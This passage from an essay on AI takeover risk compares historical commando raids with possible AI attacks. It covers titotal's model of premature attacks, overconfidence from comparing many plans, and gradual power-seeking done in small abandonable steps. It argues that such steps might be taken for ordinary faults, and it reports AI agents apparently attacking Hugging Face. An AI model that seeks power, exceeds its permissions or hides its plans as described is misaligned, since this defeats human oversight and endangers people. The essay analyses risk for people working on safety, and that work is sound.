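The result depends on how many different guesses there are. With ten AIs, the first attack in titotal's model typically comes after 7.5 years, and with three there is a fair chance that it comes on time. A thousand copies of one model might all make nearly the same guess, so they could count as one AI. titotal expects more variety than that, and counts each version of a model separately. But developers train their models on much of the same material, so even different models may be wrong in the same direction.

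titotal also found a case in which the AIs win. If the first systems need 100 years of preparation and know it fairly accurately, they are still waiting when much better systems arrive that need only one. Cutting the first systems' needs from 100 years to 70 made the first attack premature again. Rapid progress together with small early errors would therefore undermine the argument. titotal considers this combination unlikely, and calls the whole model speculative.

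An AI that understood the danger of overconfidence could wait for a larger margin. But while it waited, people might discover the plan or a rival system might act first. titotal adds that some AIs might accept terrible odds if they cared enough about the prize, and that a weak system has the most reason to hurry, since its developers will soon replace it.

Searching through many plans makes overconfidence worse. Suppose a planner compares 20 plans that each have a 50 per cent chance of success, and its estimates are off by about 15 percentage points in either direction. On average, the most promising plan will appear to have a 78 per cent chance of success. If the planner compares a thousand such plans, the best will look almost certain to work, although its true chance is still 50 per cent. A system could correct for this if it knew how large its errors were, but it would need feedback to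 learn that, and an untried plan provides none.

The Son Tay commanders were almost certain of success when the camp was already empty. Their confidence came from rehearsals, which showed how well their soldiers could carry out the raid but not whether the prisoners were still there. An AI could be overconfident in its plan for the same reason if its simulations left out whatever would go wrong.

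### Plans that do not resemble raids

An AI that wanted power might not need a sudden, irreversible act like a raid. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as an open takeover by an uncontrollable system, and accumulative risks, in which smaller harms gradually weaken a society's institutions. The record of raids is relevant mainly to decisive risks.

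An AI can rehearse a gradual plan by carrying it out. If it gains a little influence at a time, in steps it can abandon when anything looks wrong, each step is practice for the next, and by the time the AI does something important it has done most of it before. The planners of Eagle Claw would have had a similar advantage if they could have turned back unseen and tried again on another night.

As McRaven's area of vulnerability shows, a slow plan is exposed for longer, so small risks add up. If a plan has 50 steps and each carries an independent 2 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of completing all of them undiscovered is only about 36 per cent. A raid that is over in half an hour gives defenders much less time to notice anything.

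However, discovery does less damage to a gradual plan than to a raid. People who found an armed force at Entebbe knew what it was, but people who found an AI exceeding its permissions might take it for an ordinary fault and correct it. The AI would then lose one step of its plan and carry on with the rest. So the 36 per cent figure matters only if somebody concludes that the incidents have a common cause.

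The gradual route may not need a plan. People could hand over decisions because AI systems make them more cheaply, until nobody could take those decisions back. Narayanan and Kapoor take harms that build up in this way very seriously, though they blame how people and companies use AI and doubt that the result would threaten human existence. A failed coup by an AI would not be evidence for or against this danger.

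Reversibility can also help defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend designing systems so that people can undo what an AI does, and limiting each system's access to what its task requires. Where that works, an AI has to take many more steps to do anything permanent. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, but agrees that there is a gap between capability and reliability and that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields.

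### Failures that nobody recognises

A failure protects people only if they notice and understand it. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concluded that the company's agents had probably carried out a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. An unauthorised action can therefore partly succeed and still be discovered.

The raids give reason to doubt that defenders always learn from what they see. At Eben Emael and Saint-Nazaire, the defenders had a warning but interpreted it to fit what they already expected. Belgian observers saw the gliders cross the border on the way to Eben Emael, and the fort still fell. A German submarine reported the ships heading for Saint-Nazaire, but German commanders decided they were probably going home.

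titotal considers the possibility that a feeble first attack would make people feel safe. The system that is worst at judging its chances may also be laughably bad at attacking, so people might conclude that there was no real threat. titotal thinks this could happen if there were only a few hostile systems, but that a series of attacks, each stronger than the last, would be hard to ignore. The essay cites the reactions to the September 11 attacks and to Chernobyl as evidence that people respond strongly to frightening new dangers.

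Others are less confident. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, answers the question in its title with "maybe", and adds that people must prepare now if they want to make use of any warning shots. It compares AI with fields that learned from disasters. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to find the cause, and six of the seven later Apollo missions sent to land on the Moon did so. Air accident investigators can also find the cause of a crash. Engineers who cannot explain why an AI behaved as it did would find it much harder to fix the cause, even if everyone agreed that something had gone badly wrong.

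*Preparing for a Warning Shot* takes a position between these. Early arguments about AI safety often assumed that disaster would come without useful warning. The essay argues that this assumption has become weaker, partly because AI systems are very good at some things and bad at others, but that almost nobody is working out what to do when a warning comes. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* makes a similar criticism of campaigners who hope that a small disaster will persuade others to agree with them.

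The North Vietnamese could respond quickly to the Son Tay raid because its purpose was obvious and they had somewhere safer to put their prisoners. People who discovered a failed attempt by an AI might have to argue about whether it was an attempt, while companies kept using the system for ordinary work.

A failed attempt could also do great harm. titotal warns sceptics that would-be conquerors have killed many people without conquering the world.
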